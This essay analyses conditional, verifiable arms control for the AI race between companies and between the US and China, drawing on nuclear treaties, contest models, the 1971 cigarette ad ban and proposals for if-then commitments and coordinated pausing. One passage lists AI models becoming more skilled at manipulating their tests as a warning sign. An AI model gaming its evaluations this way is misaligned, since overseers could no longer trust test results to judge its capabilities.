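# Verified conditional arms control for corporate and military AI races

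## Arms control, verification and the competition in AI

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit weapons or other capabilities while they remain rivals. Governments developed most of its methods during the Cold War to limit nuclear weapons. In recent years, researchers, officials and the heads of some AI companies have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, in which companies or states would each slow the development of the most capable systems on condition that their rivals did the same and that everyone could check compliance.

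### Terms from nuclear diplomacy

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote the best-known definition of arms control in 1961. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes their view that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". They argue that both sides want to avoid a war neither sought, to hold down the costs and risks of competing in arms, and to limit the violence if war comes. Arms control differs from disarmament. Schelling (2005), the reprint of a 1960 essay, urges readers to look past disarmament to "the entire area of military collaboration with potential enemies", since a state can collaborate in this way without giving up its armed forces or its distrust. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range missile launchers for five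 years but kept their missiles aimed at each other. Arms control also requires mutual restraint, so the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* leaves out the disarmament that the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s.

Non-proliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to those who lack it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five that had already tested them kept theirs. Much American AI policy takes the same approach. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China without limiting what American companies do with the same chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to these chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. A Chinese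 official could reasonably see these controls as an attempt to win the race rather than to limit it.

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but it went unratified for years, partly because American officials doubted that they could detect cheating. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out how well their instruments could measure the size of a blast. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper, cites the experiment as a case of technical cooperation that helped arms control.

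A conditional commitment is a promise of restraint that binds only while stated conditions are met, usually that rivals show the same restraint. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Kennedy could make this offer without inspectors because an atmospheric test scatters fallout that other countries can detect. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Underground tests, which were much harder to detect from abroad, remained legal.

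### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building them requires specialised chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. Only a few factories, chiefly in Taiwan, can make the best ones. Cloud and AI companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres with enough electricity and cooling to run them day and night.

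The developer uses the chips there to train the model on an enormous body of text and other data, split into small fragments called tokens. For each token, the model predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. This further training turns a text predictor into an assistant, or an agent that works through long tasks by itself. Finally, the company deploys the finished model by running many copies and selling access to them, or by publishing the weights for others to run.

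Compute is the processing work that training or running a model takes. As a rule of thumb, the first stage of training needs about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used on each token and D is the number of tokens. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 50,000 of them would take about 70 days. They would draw roughly 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The same training takes fewer of the newer chips, but developers have used much of that gain for larger models.

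Equipment on this scale is hard to hide. Outside analysts can estimate the output of chip factories, follow shipments, and look for large buildings with large power lines. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that the Chinese company Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and calculates that this would still amount to only about 5, 4 and 2 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in those years. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate, which leaves a wide margin for error. Even so, Chinese labs rent or smuggle some of the chips they need, as Dan Wang reports in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026).

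The finished model, on the other hand, is a file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download (discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). No later agreement could recall the downloaded copies. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

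Proposals for AI agreements therefore tend to begin with the hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verifiability in *Verification for International AI Governance* as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. Starting from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they conclude that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Even in a data centre, an inspector who only counts the chips cannot tell how they are being used, because the same chips can train a new model, run an old one for paying customers, or carry out research experiments.

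### The race between companies and the race between states

AI companies compete for customers, capital and staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but according to Karpf the company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. A company that holds a model back for safety risks losing customers to a rival that does not, and may then lose investors and researchers too.

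Competition for staff can also push companies toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls asking recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice, and calls this a "race to the top". The account is flattering to Amodei's own company, but the same passage concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

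States compete for economic and military power. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest between the two countries that will shape the global balance of power for decades. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack. Fear of coming second makes this race hard to leave. Writing in Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib call the race misguided, but they take seriously the fear that a state that fell behind could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance.

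The same firms, chips and models serve both the corporate and the military AI race. Adamson, Khan and colleagues write in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that chips enable both economic growth and new military capabilities. Events in June 2026 showed the same dual use of firms and models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. That month the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Later in June the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with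 U.S. safety debate* (2026). Officials in Beijing also see commercial models as a security matter. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI makes it easier to find and exploit security flaws, ABC News reports.

Chinese companies have less room to resist their government than American ones. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Beijing wants them to buy domestic chips, and that their leaders cannot forget its regulatory crackdown on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. In both countries, an agreement in either the corporate or the military race affects the other race. If American companies agreed to slow down, their government would want to know what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. If the two governments agreed on limits, they would have to impose them on firms that must satisfy investors and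 customers.

### The competition in late 2026

American companies led China's in late 2026. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, put the gap between their best models at six to nine months in November and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. That fits the longer record of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months from 2023 to early 2026, and by seven on average. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But a joint American and British government assessment put the model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports, and by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth. China Daily's *China narrowing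 AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, gives a performance gap of only about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Both kinds of figure can be right, since a small difference in test scores may still take months to make up. China also has many more contenders, with dozens of strong labs against three American champions, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. AI also does a growing share of AI research. Models already write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes a drastic acceleration since the summer to AI's growing ability to build its successors.

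Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. The American lead over China is shorter than that. If American companies stopped entirely and Chinese ones kept their pace, the best Chinese models would probably catch up in less than a year. Slowing down instead of stopping would use up the lead more gradually, and Chinese labs that learn from American models by distillation might lose some speed as well. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could make rivals less patient. If a few months' lead in automated research can grow into a much longer one, each side has more to lose by waiting to see whether the other keeps its word.

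### The question of a workable promise

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. In September Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with China. Later that month the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to go much further. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance towards superintelligence, cap the scale of training and track chips.

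All of these plans face the problem of mutual distrust, which Wagman (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. If American labs slow down while China continues at full speed, the United States may give up a strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers but believes that American labs are secretly advancing, it has a strong incentive to defect. Wagman, who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments can cooperate without trust because neither gains from losing control of its own systems. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, but also unnecessary as long as cheating is detectable and the consequences are serious enough. This leaves open how much detection is enough. It is also unclear whether Beijing would accept the terms on offer. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety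 while maintaining export controls, which Chinese negotiators might interpret as a request to stay behind.

A promise to stop if rivals also stop, and if their compliance can be checked, has to meet three conditions to be workable. It has to define what will stop, such as training runs above a certain size, or each party will decide for itself what it has promised. It has to cover every rival who could take the lead while the others wait, because a single holdout, meaning a capable company or state that stays outside, can undo the agreement. Finally, the other parties have to be able to discover a breach and respond to it within the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the limit would need to reach the forbidden capability. If breakout takes three months, an inspection system that needs four months to expose a secret training run is too slow, however accurate it is.

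## Why a race can cost both sides and change nothing between them

A promise to stop if rivals stop is worth making only if the race uses up something the rivals would like to keep. In 1980 the American economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of contests that do this. He was thinking of lobbying, in which several firms spend money to win a licence that only one of them can have, and their spending does not make the licence more valuable. The same arithmetic applies to any positional competition, meaning one in which the reward depends on rank, so equal effort by everyone cancels out.

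### Tullock's contest

Every rival in the model decides how much to spend and loses the money whether it wins or not. Its chance of winning is its share of the total. A rival that spends x while the others spend Y between them wins with probability x/(x + Y), and if the prize is worth V, its expected net gain is

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)². It pays to go on spending until that figure falls to 1, the cost of the unit. When n rivals are all alike and all reach this point together, Y equals (n − 1)x, and the condition simplifies to

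x = (n − 1)V/n².

No rival can then gain by changing only its own spending, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) derives a more general version for rivals who divide the prize in proportion to their spending, as firms divide a market. With the simple payoffs used here, the answer is the same whether the rivals share the prize or one takes it all.

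Together, n rivals for a prize worth V spend (n − 1)V/n. Two rivals spend half the prize's value, four spend three-quarters, and ten spend nine-tenths.

Two rivals compete for a prize of 100. If each spends 25, each has an even chance of winning and can expect to net 50 − 25 = 25. If both accept a spending cap of 4, the odds are still even, because 4 out of 8 is the same share as 25 out of 50, but each can now expect to net 50 − 4 = 46. The extra 21 that each spent without the cap only offset the other's extra 21.

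But each side can profit by cheating on a cap of 4. Against a rival who spends Y, the most profitable reply is √(VY) − Y, which is 16 when Y = 4. A cheat who spends 16 wins four times out of five and nets 80 − 16 = 64, while the rival who kept the promise nets 20 − 4 = 16. Once the victim finds out, its best reply to 16 is to spend 24. The cheat's best reply to 24 is almost exactly 25, so both sides are nearly back to their original spending.

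### Two kinds of dilemma

The table gives one side's expected net gain, to the nearest whole number, for three levels of its own spending and three of its rival's.

| Own spending | Rival spends 4 | Rival spends 16 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 16 | 10 |
| 16 | 64 | 34 | 23 |
| 25 | 61 | 36 | 25 |

Spending 4 is the worst choice in every column, yet both sides would rather be at 4 together than at 16 or 25 together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Trust doesn't help, because a side that is certain its rival will spend 4 still does best by spending 16. Restraint isn't worthwhile in a single round, but it can become so if the game repeats and each side can detect and respond to cheating.

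An assurance game looks similar, but each side wants to hold back if it is sure the other will, and races if it is not. Suppose that a race by either side exposes both to an accident that costs each of them 20. Two restrained rivals still net 46 each, but a lone cheat now nets 44 instead of 64, and the victim ends up with −4. If both race, spending 16 each, each nets 14. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, since 46 is more than 44, but racing is still the best reply to racing, since 14 is more than −4. Verification can provide most of what is needed to keep both sides restrained in such a game, because a party that can see its rival holding back does better by holding back too.

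In this example, any shared loss above 18 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is over whether the shared loss exceeds a threshold like this. Wagman's case for cooperation without trust, for example, works only if the shared loss from losing control of AI is large enough. A leader who thinks losing control is unlikely, or that it will happen only to careless rivals, still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

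### Unequal rivals

When rivals are unequal, as most are, the form of the limit matters as much as its size. Suppose the weaker side pays three times as much for each unit of effort, as a company cut off from the best chips might. With the prize still at 100, the stronger side buys 18.75 units of effort in equilibrium and the weaker side buys 6.25, so the odds are three to one in the stronger side's favor. Each side spends 18.75, and the stronger side nets about 56 while the weaker side nets about 6.

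If each side cuts its effort by half, the odds remain three to one and each saves a little over 9, so the stronger side nets about 66 and the weaker about 16. Any equal proportional cut preserves the odds and benefits both sides, but an equal cap on effort can shift the odds toward the weaker side. If neither side may exceed 6.25 units, the weaker side gives up nothing and its chance of winning rises from one in four to one in two. It now nets about 31, while the stronger side would refuse the cap because its net falls to about 44, less than it made in the unrestricted race.

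A cap on spending would have a different effect. Both sides spend 18.75, so limiting each to 10 would leave the odds at three to one. An equal limit on chips would favour the side with fewer chips, but an equal limit on spending would favour neither side, at least until the weaker side found a cheaper supplier. This is one reason rivals who agree that they should stop can still fight for years over ratios.

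### Positional externalities

The economist Robert Frank gave the name "positional externality" to the harm that one person's effort does to the relative standing of others. A candidate who buys a more expensive suit for a job interview looks better only relative to the other candidates, who now look slightly worse and may have to buy better suits themselves. Frank often used Thomas Schelling's example of ice hockey players. When free to choose, they skated without helmets for a small edge, but they would vote for a rule that made everyone wear one.

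Under Tullock's formula, when two rivals each spend 25 on a prize of 100, one more unit of spending by either raises its own expected winnings by 1 and lowers the rival's by 1. The spender breaks even, so together the two lose the full amount of the extra spending. Neither has any reason to take the rival's loss into account. Frank called rules that restrain everyone in such cases "positional arms control agreements."

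### The cigarette advertising ban

The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising comes close to a natural experiment in forced mutual restraint. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, President Nixon signed it into law in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971, late enough for the commercials to run during the New Year's Day football games. The companies had been fighting for shares of a shrinking market. An article from the Cato Institute says that cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year from 1964 to 1970, and that the manufacturers responded with fierce advertising competition. Once the ban was in force, each company could see for itself whether its rivals were complying, because television commercials are public.

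The evidence supports Frank and Tullock on waste. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* uses annual data from 1963 to 2002 to estimate how far the industry's mix of spending departed from the cheapest mix that would have sold the same number of cigarettes. Broadcasting carried about 70 percent of the industry's advertising messages before the ban. The paper concludes that the ideal amount of broadcast advertising for the whole industry was zero, and that its measure of misallocated spending fell by about 89 percent after the ban. With 40 yearly observations, the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the drop was large. Most of the improvement was in marketing, though the paper finds that the ban also affected production efficiency.

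Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, reports that total advertising spending fell sharply straight after the ban but passed its old level within five years. Gallet (1999), in *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior*, found that some of the money went into print. By the 1980s, the companies were marketing mainly through payments to retailers and discount coupons. The journal version of Qi's study, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74 percent of the rebound to the dynamics of competition in the industry and 26 percent to learning. The ban had limited one kind of marketing and left the companies free to compete through others. An AI agreement that capped only the size of training runs might have the same result, with the money moving to better data, higher salaries for researchers or running more copies of existing models.

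The evidence on whether the ban raised profits is mixed. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban, concluded that competition had weakened, and found that industry profits rose significantly. One study of tobacco companies' share prices found a gain, and two found none. Even a clear rise in profits would have more than one explanation, because the ban freed the companies from most anti-smoking commercials as well as from each other's advertising. Broadcasters had carried the anti-smoking commercials from 1968 to 1970 under a rule that required them to air both sides of a controversy. According to the Cato article, smoking fell faster in those three years, by 2.6 percent a year.

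The leading cigarette brands had been losing market share before the 1971 advertising ban, but their shares held steady afterwards. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (Holak and Reddy, 1986) found that smokers became much more likely to stay with the brand they already bought, and raised the possibility that the ban kept new competitors out. *Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage* (Doraszelski and Markovich, 2007) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, two firms advertise year after year to build up goodwill, and a ban can help one of them dominate because it makes customers more expensive to reach, and a small firm facing a large one may then give up trying. So a limit that treats every company alike can still protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Companies that trail in AI would have good reason to ask whether the leader's offer of mutual restraint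 would protect its lead in the same way.

### Spending safety instead of money

Rivals can also compete by taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first truly powerful AI in which precautions slow a team down. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

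Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. On the other hand, it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and would then face a greater risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

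s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A higher μ raises it, because when skill counts for more, cutting corners buys less of an advantage.

The table works out the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
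|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race far more dangerous here, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent.

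In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. When every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the threat from the runner-up leads it to choose a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the two and e is enmity. If e = 1 and the gap is 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. Teams that could not see how close they were would be more careful. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

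This is awkward for arms control, which depends on rivals learning about each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and so to reach an agreement. The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in a collection of essays, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She sees the greatest danger in a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. The two arguments concern different dangers, laboratory accidents and conflict between states, and both could be right. If so, inspectors would do best to confirm that each side is keeping to the limit while revealing as little as possible about how close the rivals are to each other.

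In this simplified model, teams choose once and a single AI determines the whole outcome, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can lose customers over a harmful one. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection, argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The real race becomes more like the model as each AI system does more to help build the next and as there is less time to correct mistakes.

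### How well AI fits the model

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their full-year forecasts total between $720 billion and $740 billion, up from a total of about $640 billion in January. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Amazon, Google and Meta all raised their forecasts over the year, and Microsoft's forecast of $170 billion is well above the roughly $140 billion that Fitzgerald had estimated for it.

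In Tullock's contest, four equal rivals would together spend $730 billion only if the prize were worth about $970 billion. If the prize were purely positional, they could all halve their investment, saving $365 billion in total, without changing anyone's chance of winning. Both figures are illustrative rather than literal, because data centres last for several years and the four companies rent much of the capacity to customers outside any race.

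Real contests also depart from the formula in both directions. Lobbyists often spend very little compared with what they stand to win, which economists call the Tullock paradox, while volunteers in laboratory experiments often spend more than the prize is worth. Dickson and colleagues can explain both patterns if each additional gain matters less to people than the one before, so that they compete relatively hard for small prizes and less hard for large ones. When the highest spender is certain to win, rivals may choose their spending at random to stay unpredictable. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, by Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, shows that total spending in such contests never exceeds the prize on average but does so in about half of individual cases. Competitors can therefore spend more in total than the prize is worth even if each of them chose sensibly.

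The claim that racing changes nothing between the competitors fits countries better than companies. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese models stayed some months behind American ones from 2023 to early 2026. Investment soared over roughly the same period, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone the four American companies spent 84 percent as much as in the whole of 2024. Both countries greatly increased their efforts, but the gap between them stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if each side's effort mostly cancelled the other's, though distillation may also have helped to keep the gap steady.

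Among companies, the lead changes quickly. Between 12 November and 11 December 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and then OpenAI again released new flagship models, and the best scores on various tests shifted with these releases. A company may spend billions of dollars on a lead that lasts for weeks. Commercial rank also changes, though more slowly. At the start of 2025 Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $1 billion, a small fraction of OpenAI's, and by the autumn of 2026 Karpf was describing it as the company that was winning.

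Military budgets provide less evidence. The US Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, less than 2 percent of what the four companies expected to invest in that calendar year. China publishes no comparable figure. Both armed forces also use commercial models and chips, so their budgets understate the effort behind military AI. Public figures cannot show whether the spending has changed the balance between them.

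### What the spending buys

Unlike Tullock's lobbyists, who produce nothing, AI companies make models that people use to write software, do research and answer questions. A data centre serves these customers equally well even if it was built to overtake a rival. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), a Fortune report on the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, describes demand for AI that is as striking as the spending on it. If the companies halved their investment, their relative positions might not change, but their customers would wait longer for better models, and patients might wait longer for any treatments those models help to find.

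Strong sales do not rule out waste, however. Suppose each company in the earlier example recovers 60 percent of its spending from customers, wherever it ranks in the race. Each unit of effort now costs it only 0.4, so in equilibrium it spends 62.5 instead of 25, and its net cost after sales is still 25. Economists have also studied contests in which effort enlarges the prize itself, and there too the rivals spend more in total than would be best for them jointly. The main objection to an agreement is that it could suit the companies but leave the public worse off, as a cartel does, because customers often get more from a product than they pay for it. Whether a slower pace is worth that loss depends on the risks it avoids, which do not appear in the companies' accounts.

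Changes of rank raise a different difficulty. The contest model holds the odds constant, but one of two evenly matched rivals will still win, and each may prefer to find out which. The odds can also shift. In another version of Doraszelski and Markovich's model, in which advertising makes customers aware of a product and price competition is fierce, both firms spend heavily while they are level. As soon as one pulls slightly ahead, the other gives up and the lead becomes permanent, so the spending decides which firm leads. Anthropic's rise suggests that a challenger in AI can gain a great deal by trying to move up, and a challenger that expects to rise will demand a lot in return for agreeing to stand still.

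The most serious objection is that the prize may be real and enormous. Many participants in the race between the United States and China believe that the winner will "rule the world", as Goldstein and Salib write in Lawfare. A larger prize makes restraint harder to keep. In the example with a cap of 4, a side gained 18 by cheating. If the prize were ten times larger and the cap stayed the same, the most a side could gain by cheating would be about 380. A government that believed in such a prize would agree to hold back only if detection were far better or if it feared accidents far more.

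In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can deliver this prize against a rival with nuclear weapons. He argues that even a state with a huge lead could not count on destroying the rival's entire arsenal in a first strike or stopping every missile fired in return. It could never test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. A state that led in AI might become much richer and stronger in conventional weapons and still not be able to invade safely. If Fearon is right, coming second is painful but survivable, and the case for joint restraint is much stronger. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were technically impossible. The same fear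 could keep both sides racing for an advantage that neither can gain.

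## How a conditional promise starts, holds and ends

Rivals who want to leave a race can offer to stop on certain conditions. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The suspension covered test explosions but not weapons research. Evidence of Soviet testing would come at first from American instruments, which could detect large explosions from far away, and later from an international inspection system. If the Soviet Union tested, the United States would be free to test again. The United States could also resume testing when the year ended, since Eisenhower would renew the suspension annually only if the inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

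A conditional commitment needs five parts: a condition, evidence that the condition is met, a restraint, a response to a breach and a way out. Negotiators who leave one vague tend to quarrel over it later.

### Danger or rivals as the condition

While Eisenhower's condition concerned a rival's conduct, AI companies began with conditions on what their own models could do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it a year later for the Carnegie Endowment under the name "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, then the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place.

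Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be a model that gives a person with a college education but no relevant expertise a better than 10 percent chance of success, with perhaps $50,000 and six months. If a model crossed it, the developer could release the model only in a form that reliably kept even determined users from getting such advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model. Since tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, requiring the protections when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

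A company can make this promise without knowing anything about its rivals. People who disagree about the danger can also support the same text, because those who think the capability is decades away expect the promise to require little more than some tests. By 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published policies along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies away from large commercial opportunities for long. He therefore suggested an escape clause, which frees a company from its promise if someone who has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. He hoped that nobody would need the clause soon, because the leading developers had all shown interest in if-then commitments. Anthropic has since revised its own pause pledge.

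The escape clause makes a promise about danger also depend on what rivals do. It releases the careful company just when a less careful one is about to take the lead.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) tries to deal with this by making one company's discovery a reason for all of them to stop. The scheme has five steps. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. The first developer, with outside help, then finds out why the model failed and adds protections. Everyone resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

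The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, on a contract between developers with financial penalties, on a single auditor who tests every company's models and tells the others when to pause, or on law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the most promising option, although only one organisation, ARC Evals (now called METR), seemed able to do the job at the time. They doubted that companies would sign a binding contract, and a company that did sign could still break it and pay the penalty.

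Under any of these versions, a failed test at one company would cost its competitors money. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company that was behind could try to trigger a pause to catch up. A company in the lead has reason not to test very hard. The paper also leaves open how dangerous is too dangerous and how similar a "similar" model must be, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would disagree on both.

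Wagman suggests something comparable for governments. The United States and China would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research by themselves, models becoming more skilled at trying to manipulate their tests, or unusual jumps in compute use. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached the dangerous capability. Continued restraint would depend on each side's confidence in the other. Amodei's call for pacing also includes a condition about China.

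### Getting both sides to start

If each of two rivals promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word forever without either stopping. They can avoid this by making each promise depend on the other's signature instead of its conduct. For example, each promises to stop on 1 March if the other has made the same promise by then. Neither has to go first, and neither is bound to stop unless the other is too.

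Treaties can make promises conditional through entry-into-force clauses. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited the size of warships and their guns. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, provided that it would take effect only when every signatory had ratified it, which happened seven months late. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy, which had not signed, did not accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, which raised the limit but left the rest of the treaty in place.

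A clause that requires everyone to join protects the members from holdouts, but it gives each required country a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 percent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, had a less demanding rule. It needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once its members held a set share of the world's advanced chips, but it would achieve little if the country or company most able to take the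 lead stayed outside.

A side can also begin alone with a move small enough to risk. In the contest for a prize of 100, two rivals each spend 25 and net 25. If one cuts its spending to 4, it nets about 10 if the other doesn't follow and 46 if it does. If it cuts to 16, it nets 23 if the other doesn't follow and 34 if it does. In a single round, the deep cut is worth trying only if the rival is more than 42 percent likely to match it, compared with 18 percent for the shallow cut.

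But a first move is hard to believe when it requires no sacrifice. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, found this peculiar, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests of unprecedented intensity and had reserved the right to test again if the United States went ahead with its already announced series. Fixing a common starting date also has a drawback. After the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled on 31 October, all three hurried through more tests in September and October.

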